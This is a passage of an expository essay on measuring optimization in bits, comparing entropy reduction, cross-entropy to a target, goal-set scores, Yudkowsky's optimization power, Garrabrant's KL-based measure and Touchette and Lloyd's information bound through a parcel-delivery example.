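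Wentworth had suggested that compression would give an absolute sense of large and small changes, which utility lacks. He was replying to a reader who imagined a world with 2^100 possible states and someone who dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them. Avoiding the disliked states narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58. Wentworth regarded the small reduction as a merit, because such an easy target takes little optimization to hit. But this reduction is calculated by counting states, while the change in cross-entropy depends on their utilities. If the disliked states have a utility of 0, ruling them out lowers the cross-entropy by 0.25 bits when the liked states have a utility of 1, and by 2.5 bits when they have a utility of 10. Wentworth's derivation allows the utilities to be multiplied by any positive number, so cross-entropy alone cannot supply the absolute scale.

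A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale could have a meaning because real systems may not always pick the best option. They may instead use something like a *softmax*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to 2^u. The scale of the utilities then affects behaviour, because it determines how strongly the system favours better options. A softmax dispatcher with a utility of 2.81 for depot 1 picks the right depot half the time, and one with a utility of 5.61 picks it seven times in eight. Another participant accepted that this might be so but asked where the scale would come from.

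One possible source is the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision-maker who weighs expected utility against the cost of processing information. In a related paper, *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012), the cost is that of moving from a base distribution to the final one. If we use the default p0 as the base and let T be the price of one bit, the decision-maker maximizes

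E[u] − T × D(p||p0)

The best p is then proportional to p0 × 2^(u/T), a softmax weighted by the default. As T falls to zero, the decision-maker maximizes expected utility. T is an exchange rate between utility and information, so utilities divided by T don't depend on the original unit. Measures based on the smallest departure from the default that still achieves a goal use the same divergence.

This explains where the scale comes from, but the scale now depends on how much effort thinking takes the decision-maker, as well as on the goal. Suppose two dispatchers both want parcels to reach depot 1, but thinking takes one of them twice as much effort as the other. Their softmax targets could be the two in the table, which put probabilities of 1/2 and 7/8 on depot 1. If each dispatcher follows their own target exactly, both have a KL divergence of zero, although one misdelivers half the parcels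 and the other an eighth. A target built with a scale taken from behaviour is therefore a poor standard for judging how well a dispatcher did, though the scale is useful for predicting what they will do.

Engineers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same choice of scale, and they set it by hand. Pure reward maximization can collapse a model's varied outputs onto a few, so a common recipe subtracts a penalty for diverging from the original model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes. The objective has the form above, with the original model as p0. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of what this amounts to. If q is proportional to p0 × 2^(u/T), then

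D(p||q) = D(p||p0) − E[u]/T + log2(Z)

with Z now the sum of p0 × 2^(u/T). Multiplying by −T gives back the penalized reward, apart from a constant. Training with the penalty is thus the same as minimizing the divergence from a target that the reward, the original model and T define together.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual advice about the direction of the divergence does not carry over well to this setting. Whether a trained model covers many good answers depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the original probabilities. The formula for q makes this plausible. If two answers earn equal rewards and the original model gives one of them 100 times the probability of the other, the target keeps that ratio at any value of T. If their original probabilities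 are equal but their rewards differ by 0.1, a T of 0.01 makes the better answer about a thousand times as likely. In both cases, a perfectly trained model would rarely give the less likely answer. GX-Chen and colleagues made small changes to the rewards so that the target gave high probability to all the good answers, which improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

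Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* recommended not using bits when utilities matter. One could set the default's expected utility to 0 and the best possible utility to 1. Perfect delivery would then score 1. The sloppy courier would score 3/7, because it raises the chance of a correct delivery from 1/8 to 1/2, and the most it could reach is 1. One could also count standard deviations of utility under the default, so that perfect delivery scores about 2.6 and the courier about 1.1. Doubling the utilities changes neither score. But the 0-to-1 scale requires a best possible outcome, and the other requires utility to have a finite, nonzero standard deviation under the default.

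### Matching a target or maximizing it

Cross-entropy and KL divergence also differ as objectives for an agent. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call them *evidence objectives* and *divergence objectives*. An agent with an evidence objective maximizes the average of log q over its expected outcomes, which is the same as minimizing H(p,q). An agent with a divergence objective minimizes D(p||q), which equals H(p,q) − H(p), so it is also rewarded for higher entropy in its outcomes.

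Millidge and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting two bell curves, with adjustable centres and widths, to a target made of two bell curves centred on 1 and 4. The fitted curves shrank to an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced the target almost exactly under the divergence objective.

Divergence objectives might explain probability matching. If one option pays off 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, always choosing the first wins 90 percent of the time. People often choose the second about a tenth of the time instead, which lowers their success rate to 82 percent. An agent that minimizes its divergence from a target of 9 to 1 would do the same. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this habit can help when circumstances change, because the agent keeps checking the less rewarding option. They did not test this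 on people, and they call for experiments. The explanation also depends on the scale of the utilities. A softmax of the two payoff rates gives 9 to 1 at one scale, but halving the utilities would give 3 to 1 and doubling them would give 81 to 1.

The entropy bonus also gives an agent a reason to explore. Let S be a hidden state of the world and O what the agent observes. Then

H(O) = I(S;O) + H(O|S)

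The uncertainty of an observation, H(O), is the information it will give about the hidden state plus the noise that would remain if the state were known. An agent that values varied observations therefore has a reason to seek informative ones, and Millidge and colleagues argue that this is the source of curiosity in such models. But noise raises H(O) just as much as information does, so the agent also has a reason to listen to static on an untuned radio, which teaches it nothing.

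*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, handles the noise differently. An active inference agent compares the observations it predicts with the ones it prefers, and chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, G. *EcoNet* (2025), which applies the theory to managing a household's energy use, writes this as a risk plus an ambiguity. With p for the predicted observations and q for the preferred ones,

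G = D(p||q) + H(O|S) = H(p,q) − I(S;O)

The ambiguity term H(O|S) cancels the bonus for noise and leaves the bonus for information. Apart from a constant, G is minus the expected utility, minus the information the agent expects to gain. In a comment on Wentworth's post, MacDermott pointed out that the utility part is exactly Wentworth's cross-entropy and that Friston often builds the preferred distribution by taking a softmax of utilities. (Critics ask why an agent that dislikes surprise would not just sit in a dark room, and the answer depends on where its preferences come from.)

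How much the information term matters depends on what the agent can observe. If observations reveal the state completely, the expected information gain equals H(p), and G equals D(p||q). With the original target for the parcel, such an agent would rather leave the parcel where the sorting machine dropped it than have it delivered correctly every time, because learning its location would yield 3 bits of information. At the other extreme, every plan may yield the same information gain, so only expected utility affects the choice. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines this case in linear systems with Gaussian noise. If the amount of noise depends on the state, information gain affects the choice again, since the agent can move to places where it sees more clearly.

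Researchers define expected free energy in more than one way. The same paper traces the differences to which part of the agent's model the preferences replace. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), for example, compares hidden states, rather than observations, with a target and adds a term for learning how the world works. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) questions the standard definition, which differs from the expression the paper gets by working out the expected value directly.

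Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent also maximizes reward. If the agent has a softmax target and the multiplier on the rewards grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. But the standard method for choosing actions is guaranteed to be optimal only one step ahead, because it evaluates a first action by adding up all the plans that begin with it, including ones the agent would later have reason to abandon. A newer version of the method assumes the agent will also choose well at later steps, and it is optimal over any finite number of steps.

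The limit also removes the dependence on the size of the utilities. As the multiplier grows, the target's probability concentrates on the best outcomes and spreads evenly over them, however much better they are than the rest. If several plans are certain to reach the best outcomes, the agent picks the one that keeps the most of those outcomes possible, as the dispatcher did by drawing lots among the four depots that could use the salt.

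## Does naming a goal set or a ranking fix it?

A target distribution needs a probability for every outcome, and few people could supply one for their own wishes. The recipient of the parcel knows only the address. The simplest repair uses nothing more than that. We choose a *goal set*, G, of outcomes that count as success, and score a process that reaches G by how unlikely success was by default:

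score = log2(1/p0(G))

For the parcel addressed to depot 1, p0(G) is 1/8, so a correct delivery scores 3 bits. Delivery to depot 5 scores 0 because depot 5 is outside G, although both controllers reduce entropy by 3 bits. For the road salt that any of depots 1 to 4 could use, p0(G) is 1/2 if the load is equally likely to start at any of the eight depots. Success then scores 1 bit, whether the dispatcher always picks depot 1 or chooses at random among the four.

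The score can also be large when there is little or no entropy to remove. Suppose a parcel is almost certain to stay in depot 5, with a 1 in 1,024 chance that somebody else would have taken it to depot 1. A van that takes it there scores 10 bits. If the chance were zero, the score would be infinite, so anyone using this measure has to give the goal a nonzero probability of being reached without the van.

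### Ashby's acceptable outcomes

Goal sets predate the attempt to count them in bits. Before Conant and Ashby settled on low entropy, they described a set of good outcomes, which came from Sommerhoff's work in 1950. They wrote that this way of defining regulation had withstood twenty years of scrutiny.

Ashby had described survival in the same way, as staying within a set of acceptable states. For a mouse that meets a cat, the set includes states in which the mouse is alive, in various postures and with one ear or two, but excludes states such as being in four pieces. For a water bath with a thermostat, the set might be the temperatures between 36°C and 37°C.

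Ashby noted that a thermostat has to hold the temperature within close limits and make those limits match the desired range. His theory then concentrates on the first task. But the game he uses to introduce the theory has an explicit goal. One player picks a row of a three-by-three table, the other sees the choice and picks a column, and the second player wins if the cell contains an *a*. The second player can always get an *a* by choosing the right column, and could just as easily always get a *b* or a *c*. If the three outcomes were equally likely by default, each of these strategies would remove log2(3), or 1.58, bits of entropy, but only the strategy that gets an *a* wins the game.

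An outcome is either in the goal set or not, and the logarithm measures how unlikely it was to be there without the optimizer. A thermostat that keeps a water bath between 36°C and 37°C scores 1 bit if the bath would have been in that range half the time without it. If the bath is outdoors and would have been in that range one time in a thousand, the score is about 10 bits.

### At least as good as the result

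Sometimes nobody has drawn a line between success and failure. A car designer wants a better car, and no particular level of quality counts as having arrived. Yudkowsky's measure, *optimization power*, handles this by letting the result draw the line. It needs a *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better that doesn't say by how much. G then consists of every outcome at least as preferred as the one achieved:

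optimization power of x = log2(1/p0(outcomes at least as preferred as x))

Yudkowsky first set this out in a September 2008 essay called *Optimization*, using a Toyota Corolla as the example. Almost none of the ways to arrange a Corolla's atoms would make a vehicle of any kind. A tiny fraction would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to hit a very small target. An optimizer with 20 bits of power can hit a target that is one in a million.

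In that version, all arrangements can count equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default distribution instead, so 2 bits of optimization power means that the default probability of doing this well was one in four.

The scores depend on how finely the ranking distinguishes outcomes. If the recipient cares only whether the parcel reaches depot 1, the other seven depots tie for last place. All eight depots are then at least as good as depot 5, so the controller that always delivers there scores log2(8/8) = 0 bits. If the recipient instead prefers nearer depots, and the depots are numbered from nearest to farthest, depot 2 scores 2 bits and depot 5 scores log2(8/5) = 0.68. Altair gives an example with several ties, in which someone flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads scores 3 bits, but two heads scores only 1, because half of the eight possible results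 have at least two heads.

No outcome can score below zero on this measure, so the average score is, oddly, positive even when nobody touches the parcel. If the recipient ranks the depots by distance, the average is 1.09 bits, since some parcels start near the top of the ranking by luck. Altair, who was also uneasy about giving the average state a positive score, prefers to measure changes. The *relative optimization* in moving from state x to state y is the score of y minus the score of x. If all eight depots are equally likely in the reference distribution and only depot 1 is correct, the van that takes a parcel from depot 5 to depot 1 scores 3 bits, and a thief who takes it back scores −3. For the road salt, the dispatcher scores 1 bit and the thief −1, whereas entropy reduction gave the dispatcher −2 bits and the thief +2.

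The contrast is sharper when failure is nearly certain by default. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one side imagines a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, so the robot scores log2(2048) = 11 bits for tidying it. But the entropy of the room's state was only about 0.006 bits beforehand, because the room was almost certain to be a mess, and the robot can't reduce entropy by more than that. A toddler who made sure the room was a mess would reduce entropy by exactly the same amount.

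These 11 bits measure how far the result differs from what would have happened otherwise, so they are not directly comparable with the bits in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which measure how much information a controller's action shares with the initial state.

### The smallest change that reaches the goal

The score log2(1/p0(G)) is also a KL divergence. Suppose a process always reaches G but otherwise leaves the default as it was. To get its outcome distribution, we set the probability of everything outside G to zero and divide the remaining default probabilities by p0(G) so that they add up to 1. This is called *conditioning* p0 on G. If c is the result, every outcome in G has become more likely by the same factor, 1/p0(G), and therefore

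D(c||p0) = Σ c(x) × log2(1/p0(G)) = log2(1/p0(G))

Now take any other distribution, r, that lies wholly in G. Since p0(x) = c(x) × p0(G) for every outcome in G,

D(r||p0) = D(r||c) + log2(1/p0(G))

The first term is zero only if r equals c. So any process that always reaches G departs from the default by at least the goal-set score, and only conditioning departs by exactly that much.

Engineers use this fact for different purposes. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) concerns databases of scanned text, in which a program assigns probabilities to many possible readings of each line. If the database keeps only some of the readings, it should keep them in their original proportions, because that distribution is the closest to the full one. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) uses the continuous version of this fact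 to define what a generative model should produce when every sample must satisfy a constraint.

For the road salt, the equation separates useful change from needless change. A haulier who takes every load to depot 1 departs from the uniform default by 3 bits. One bit is needed to get the salt to a depot that can use it, and the other two come from always choosing the same one of the four usable depots. Entropy reduction counts all 3 bits, while the goal-set score counts only the first.

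### What a ranking leaves out

So far each process has either always reached the goal or always missed it. The sloppy courier gets the parcel to depot 1 half the time. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel handle such cases by averaging the optimization power of the outcomes. If only depot 1 counts, the courier's average is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 bits.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents. One achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while the other always achieves either the second best or the fourth best. We cannot tell from the ranking alone which agent does better on average, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next. Averaging the bits gives an answer only by treating them as utilities.

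These substitute utilities depend on the default, so they can change even when nobody's wishes do. Suppose the recipient ranks the depots by distance, and we compare a guaranteed delivery to depot 2 with a coin flip between depots 1 and 3. With the uniform default, the guaranteed delivery scores 2 bits and the coin flip averages (3 + 1.42)/2 = 2.21, so the coin flip scores higher. Now suppose the distances stay the same, but the sorting machine leaves parcels at depots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 3/16, 1/16 and 1/4. Depot 2 is still worth 2 bits, but depot 1 is now worth 2.42 and depot 3 only 1, so the coin flip averages 1.71 and the guaranteed delivery scores higher.

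Altair accepts that choosing between gambles requires utilities, but regards that as a problem for agents, which have to act before they know the result. On this view, optimization is broader and simpler than agency, and requires only an ordering. A ball rolling into a crater doesn't choose between gambles, and we only need to know which heights are lower to say that it has moved down and how surprising its final height is.

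*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds that even with no chance involved, the ranking leaves some choices open, including when to evaluate the state. One process may reach an excellent state briefly and then slip, while another settles into a good state and stays there. Requiring every step to be at least as good as the last would rule out processes that accept a setback for a later gain, such as taking an engine apart to repair it. Altair judges only the later state, and includes in that state anything about the past that still matters, such as an agent's memory of it.

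MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also wanted the measure to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Getting the second best of three outcomes should be a greater achievement, they argue, if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Their first attempt calculates how far the average utility by default exceeds the utility of the worst outcome. It then finds the fraction of this surplus that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the logarithm as before. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't affect the result.

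They gave this version up because it depends too heavily on the worst outcome, which may be made up. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best supplies 10/19 of the surplus, so achieving it scores 0.93 bits. If we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability, achieving the best scores 1.58 bits. The formula also fails in the case that motivated it. With only the three real outcomes, the worst supplies none of the surplus, so the second best scores zero however good it is.

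### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant found a way to use utilities that keeps the link with KL divergence. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel presented it later in 2023 in a follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures*. The goal-set score is the smallest KL divergence from the default that makes success certain. Garrabrant's score is the smallest KL divergence from the default that makes expected utility at least as high as the process achieved.

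If the process does at least as well as the default, so that E_p[u] ≥ E_p0[u], the score is

min D(r||p0), over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_p[u]

If it does worse than the default, the score is negative:

−min D(r||p0), over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≤ E_p[u]

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives a short proof that, among all distributions with a given average, the closest to a base distribution is the base reweighted by an exponential factor. The distribution r that achieves the minimum is therefore proportional to p0 × 2^(λu), with λ chosen to produce the required expected utility. (When the required value is the highest possible, r is the default conditioned on the best outcomes.) This formula is the softmax weighted by the default that Ortega and Braun derived from a penalty for thinking, with λ in place of 1/T. But here the required expected utility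 determines λ, so nobody has to choose a unit, and doubling the utilities halves λ without changing the score.

The same proof shows that for any p with the same expected utility as r,

D(p||p0) = D(p||r) + D(r||p0)

The total departure from the default again splits into a needless part and a necessary part, and the score is the necessary part.

When only depot 1 counts as success, the score depends only on the chance of a correct delivery. If that chance is s, and s is above 1/8, the closest distribution puts s on depot 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, so the score is

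s × log2(s/(1/8)) + (1 − s) × log2((1 − s)/(7/8))

Suppose a controller gets the parcel to depot 1, the correct one, with probability 7/8 and otherwise leaves it at one of the other seven depots at random. Its score is 7/8 × log2(7) − 1/8 × log2(7) = 2.11 bits. If it instead sends the parcel to depot 5 with probability 7/8 and to each of the others with probability 1/56, it departs from the default by the same 2.11 bits, but the chance of a correct delivery falls from 1/8 to 1/56. The smallest departure from the default that lowers the chance that far is 0.11 bits, so the score is −0.11 bits.

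| What happens to the parcel | Entropy reduction | Average optimization power | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves it | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| The sloppy courier takes it | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| It goes to depot 1 with probability 7/8 | 2.11 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| It always goes to depot 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| It goes to depot 5 with probability 7/8 | 2.11 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| It always goes to depot 5 | 3.00 | 0 | −0.19 |

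The courier's 0.60 bits illustrate the split. The closest distribution with the same success rate puts 1/2 on depot 1 and 1/14 on each of the others, which is the first target distribution from the previous section. The courier's divergence from it is 0.40 bits, because the courier's mistakes favour depot 2 for no good reason. Adding this to the 0.60 bits gives the 1 bit by which the courier reduces entropy.

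Certain failure scores −0.19 bits, a small penalty because seven parcels in eight would have missed depot 1 anyway. The penalty would be much larger where success was likely by default. If parcels reached depot 1 with probability 7/8 when left alone, always sending them to depot 5 would score −3 bits.

Garrabrant's score also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose depot 1 has a utility of 1, depot 2 has a utility of 0.9, and the rest have 0. Always delivering to depot 2 scores 1.59 bits. If depot 2 has a utility of only 0.1, the same delivery scores −0.01, because leaving the parcel where it fell would have given a slightly higher expected utility of 0.1375. Yudkowsky's optimization power is 2 bits in both cases. When the outcome is certain, Garrabrant's score is never higher than Yudkowsky's, because conditioning the default on "at least this good" always yields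 enough expected utility, and a smaller change to the default may also yield enough.

Garrabrant's choice of direction for the divergence matters, because minimizing D(p0||r) instead would give certain delivery to depot 1 an infinite score. Both directions happen to give 2.11 bits for the controller that succeeds 7/8 of the time, but at a 99 percent success rate, Garrabrant's gives 2.89 bits and the reverse gives 5.27. Under the reversed version, each further tenfold reduction in failures adds nearly 3 bits, without limit, which might be appropriate for a nuclear plant. Under Garrabrant's version, going from 99 percent to certainty adds 0.11 bits.

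### Six conditions that leave only expected utility

*Optimisation Measures* also asks what a measure of this kind should satisfy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down six formal conditions on a score that depends on the default p0, the outcome distribution p and the utility function u:

1. A small change in p0, p or u changes the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
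3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as by default.
5. For a given default and utility function, higher expected utility means a higher score.
6. If a process follows one policy with some probability and another policy otherwise, its score is the average of the two scores, weighted by those probabilities.

Each of the six sounds reasonable, and the second and third follow because the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. But together they leave almost no choice.

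To see why, fix the default and the utility function and begin with the last condition. Any outcome distribution is a mixture of certainties, so the score must be the average under p of some number s(x) attached to each outcome. By the fifth condition, these numbers put every pair of gambles in the same order as the utilities do. Two sets of numbers can agree about all gambles only if one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other, so s(x) = a × u(x) + b for some positive a. The fourth condition fixes b, and we get

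score = a × (E_p[u] − E_p0[u])

The first condition requires *a* to vary smoothly. The second and third require it to halve when all the utilities double, and to stay the same when they all shift by the same constant. Nothing else restricts *a*, so the score is the gain in expected utility, on a scale that still has to be chosen. Dividing by the largest possible gain produces the 0-to-1 scale from the previous section, and dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default produces the other scale suggested there.

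This result is awkward for anyone who hoped optimization would have its own mathematics, as information does. Rescaled expected utility has no logarithm, and it doesn't add up the way bits do. Suppose two parcels start independently at random depots, and the goal is to get both to depot 1. The default chance is 1/64, so complete success scores 6 bits, or 3 for each parcel. On the 0-to-1 scale, complete success scores 1 however many parcels the goal involves.

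Every measure in bits must therefore break at least one condition. The reduction in Wentworth's cross-entropy equals the gain in expected utility with *a* fixed at 1, so it breaks only the second. Average optimization power meets the second, third and sixth conditions. It breaks the fourth, since the untouched parcel in the table scores 0.38 bits, and the fifth, since it can rate guaranteed delivery to depot 2 above the default when the default has the higher expected utility. It also breaks the first, because it jumps when two nearly tied outcomes become exactly tied. Entropy reduction doesn't depend on utility, so it trivially meets the second and third conditions but breaks the fifth.

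Garrabrant's measure does not meet the sixth condition. Suppose a controller delivers every parcel correctly on a random half of the days, and nobody moves the parcels on the other days. The scores for the two kinds of day are 3 bits and 0, which average 1.5. But the overall chance of a correct delivery is 9/16, for which the measure gives 0.78 bits. This makes some sense in information-theoretic terms, because someone with only the pooled results doesn't know which days the controller worked. Of the six conditions, this seems the least important to keep, because the fifth already ensures that better gambles score higher.

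Garrabrant's measure can also break the first condition at an exact tie. If depot 1 is the best and depot 2 is very slightly worse, always delivering to depot 1 scores 3 bits, because nothing else achieves as high an expected utility. If the two are equally good, conditioning on delivery to depot 1 or depot 2 achieves the same expected utility, so the score drops to 2 bits. The jump occurs only when the process achieves the highest possible expected utility.

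### Should difficulty count?

A different objection is that all these measures give high scores for getting what one wants, however easy it was. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first shows vastly more optimization power by Yudkowsky's measure, although both are equally easy to press. The commenter is also reluctant to credit somebody with great power for being perfectly happy in front of the television. On this view, the measure should depend on how hard the result was to bring about. A taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, though someone may want one just as much in both places.

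The default distribution already accounts for part of this. Tacos are rarer in deserts, so getting one there counts as more bits of optimization. The commenter anticipated this reply and argued that it moves the whole problem into the choice of default. Another participant worried that the measure depends on ignorance, since nothing an optimizer did would surprise someone who knew everything about it.

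The tidying robot example answers the worry about ignorance. The robot's 11 bits come from comparing the tidy room with the room as it would have been without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot, which its builder may understand completely. Becoming surer that the room would have been a mess raises the score. Anyone who distrusts imagined worlds can run an experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens each time. This doesn't answer the example of the buttons, because an experiment would confirm that pressing the first button made an enormous difference.

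Yudkowsky's essays contain two ideas that help more with the buttons. One is to count plans instead of outcomes. If we know the utilities and the likely consequences of each plan, we can calculate the fraction of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. If the only options are to press one of two buttons, pressing the right one counts as 1 bit of optimization, however good the outcome, and the rest is credited to whoever built the button.

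The other is to divide optimization power by the resources used, which Yudkowsky proposed as a measure of intelligence. A commenter on *Optimization* had pointed out that if time and effort don't count, the best method is usually exhaustive search. By Yudkowsky's measure, natural selection is stupid despite its extraordinary results, because it uses far more time and material than human engineers do.

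Neither a goal set nor a ranking gives a measure of difficulty that holds for everyone. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape with many. Finding the highest point by chance may be equally unlikely in both, but a climber who always goes uphill will succeed in the first and probably get stuck in the second. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, which depends on how one searches, and that a problem that baffles one mind may be trivial for another. He gave the example of checkers, which a program can now play provably correctly from the opening position. If known solutions counted as easy, playing checkers perfectly would take no optimization.

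## Does steering toward a goal still require information?

The measures that distinguish the right depot from the wrong one all use a target, a goal set or a ranking. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which limits how far a controller can reduce entropy with a given amount of information, uses none of these. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem for readers in agent foundations, starts from the idea that agents are special because they model their environment for a purpose, but the theorem deals only with the modelling. On the ring road, it gives the same 3 bits of information for a controller that always delivers to depot 5 as for one that always delivers to depot 1. A version for steering would have to connect information with reaching the correct depot, and the theorem's proof shows why such a version is hard to obtain.

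### Why one bit of information buys one bit of entropy

Touchette and Lloyd first proved the bound by treating the controlled system and its surroundings as one closed system that conserves entropy. Their 2004 proof is simpler. Once a sighted policy has picked an action, it differs from a blind policy that always takes that action only in which starting states it acts on.

Take the controller that checks only which half of the ring road a parcel is in. It leaves parcels in depots 1 to 4 alone and sends the others four stops on. Now look only at the parcels it sends on. A blind controller that always sent parcels four stops on would treat them in the same way, if it received only parcels from depots 5 to 8. The blind term in the theorem is the largest reduction from any starting distribution, and "equally likely to be in depots 5 to 8" is one such distribution. So the entropy of this group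 cannot fall by more than the blind term. The same holds for the group of starting states behind any action a:

H(X|a) − H(Y|a) ≤ ΔH(best blind)

Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ ΔH(best blind)

By definition, H(X|A) is H(X) − I(X;A). And if we put the groups back together and forget which parcel came from which, we can only become less certain where a parcel is, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Substituting both into the inequality gives the theorem:

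H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH(best blind) + I(X;A)

Keeping track of what the last step throws away turns the inequality into an exact account:

ΔH = average reduction within the groups + I(X;A) − I(Y;A)

The controller that checks which half of the ring a parcel is in splits the initial 3 bits of uncertainty into two groups with 2 bits each. Neither action changes the entropy of its group. Both groups end up spread over the same depots, 1 to 4, so mixing them adds no entropy and the total falls by 1 bit. The controller that moves parcels from odd-numbered depots forward and those from even-numbered depots back also splits the parcels into two groups of 2 bits, but the first group ends up in even-numbered depots and the second in odd-numbered ones. The final depot therefore still shows which action the controller took, so I(Y;A) is 1 bit, and mixing the groups raises the entropy back to 3 bits.

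Touchette and Lloyd prove a related condition for the case where every action removes the same amount of entropy, whether it acts on all the starting states or only on those for which the policy chooses it. A sighted policy then removes one extra bit of entropy for every bit of information exactly when the final state is statistically independent of the action.

The mixing term also accounts for the loose estimate in the guessing game with five binary digits. The policy that reads four digits and always guesses 1 for the last uses 4 bits of information, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17. An observer who also records each guess can skip the mixing step. Given the guess, the final string averages 0.94 bits of entropy instead of 2.83, so the estimate rises to 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. But an observer with such good records could probably calculate the mutual information directly.

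### With a target, the information term disappears

A natural way to turn this into a theorem about steering is to replace the entropy H(p) with the cross-entropy H(p,q) to a target distribution q, since lowering cross-entropy is the same as raising expected utility. The first step of the proof still holds, so within each group the sighted policy cannot do better than the best blind policy does from its best start.

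The other two steps relied on a property that cross-entropy lacks. Cross-entropy is a plain average of log2(1/q) over the outcomes, so the average over the groups always equals the cross-entropy of the whole. Sorting parcels by action doesn't lower it, and mixing them again doesn't raise it. Writing p(X) and p(Y) for the distributions before and after the action, we are left with

H(p(X),q) − H(p(Y),q) ≤ best blind improvement from any start

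This inequality no longer includes the information term, so it implies that a sighted policy can never improve on its starting point by more than some blind policy could.

In an online discussion of the proof, one participant derived this inequality and found it weird, suspecting that letting the blind policy choose its starting distribution allows a lot of "cheating". Suppose a lock opens when somebody enters the right password. A blind policy does best when the password is certain to be a particular string and the policy always enters that string. The inequality then implies only that nobody can do better than a person who knew the password.

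A second participant explained why this always happens. Expected utility is linear, so the expected gain of any policy is a weighted average of the gains from pairs of a starting state and an action. One of those pairs has the highest gain. If the system is certain to start in that state, a blind policy that always takes that action achieves the highest possible gain. This participant had run into the same obstacle when trying to prove a version of the theorem for utility, and had found no elegant and general way around it.

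In the depot example, the earlier target puts 1/2 on depot 1 and 1/14 on each of the others. A sighted controller that delivers every parcel to depot 1 improves the cross-entropy by 2.46 bits, from 3.46 to 1. If a parcel is certain to start in depot 5, a blind controller that sends everything four stops on also delivers it to depot 1, and the cross-entropy improves by 2.81 bits, from 3.81 to 1. The blind controller scores higher only because its parcel started in a worse place.

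Choosing the start this way gains no entropy reduction on the ring road, because a parcel that is certain to be in depot 5 has no entropy to remove.

### A coin to match

Information can still be useful for reaching a goal even though the inequality holds. Suppose a fair coin is on the table under a cup, and somebody has to place a second coin with the same side up. Without looking under the cup, they have a 1/2 chance of success whatever they do. With the same starting distribution, looking gives them one bit of information and raises that chance to 1.

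Comparing the sighted policy with the best blind policy *from the same start* does not repair the theorem. The gap between them can still exceed the mutual information, because it scales with the unit of utility, which is arbitrary. Looking under the cup lowers the cross-entropy by 5 bits if a match has 10 more units of utility than a mismatch, and by 500 bits if it has 1,000 more, but it provides one bit of information either way.

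Even with the unit fixed, some bits of information raise the chance of success much more than others. Suppose a lock has a password of five binary digits, with all 32 passwords equally likely. Someone who reads some of the digits and guesses the rest at random doubles their chance of opening it with each digit they read. The first digit raises the chance from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of about 0.03, while the fifth raises it from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 0.5. But the base-2 logarithm of the chance rises by exactly one bit with each digit. If we want one bit of information to be worth one bit of steering, we should therefore measure success by the logarithm of its probability.

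### A bound for goals

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a theorem that does this. Part of the motivation comes from another way to write entropy. For eight depots,

H(p) = 3 − D(p||uniform)

where "uniform" gives each depot a probability of 1/8. Reducing entropy therefore means moving away from the uniform distribution. Touchette and Lloyd's proof works just as well if we replace the uniform distribution with any other fixed one, so it limits how far a policy can move outcomes *away* from a given distribution. Somebody with a goal wants to move them toward one.

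The new theorem looks at each starting state separately. Let p_x be the distribution of outcomes when the system starts in state x and the policy acts. The policy's loss is

L = average over x of D(q||p_x)

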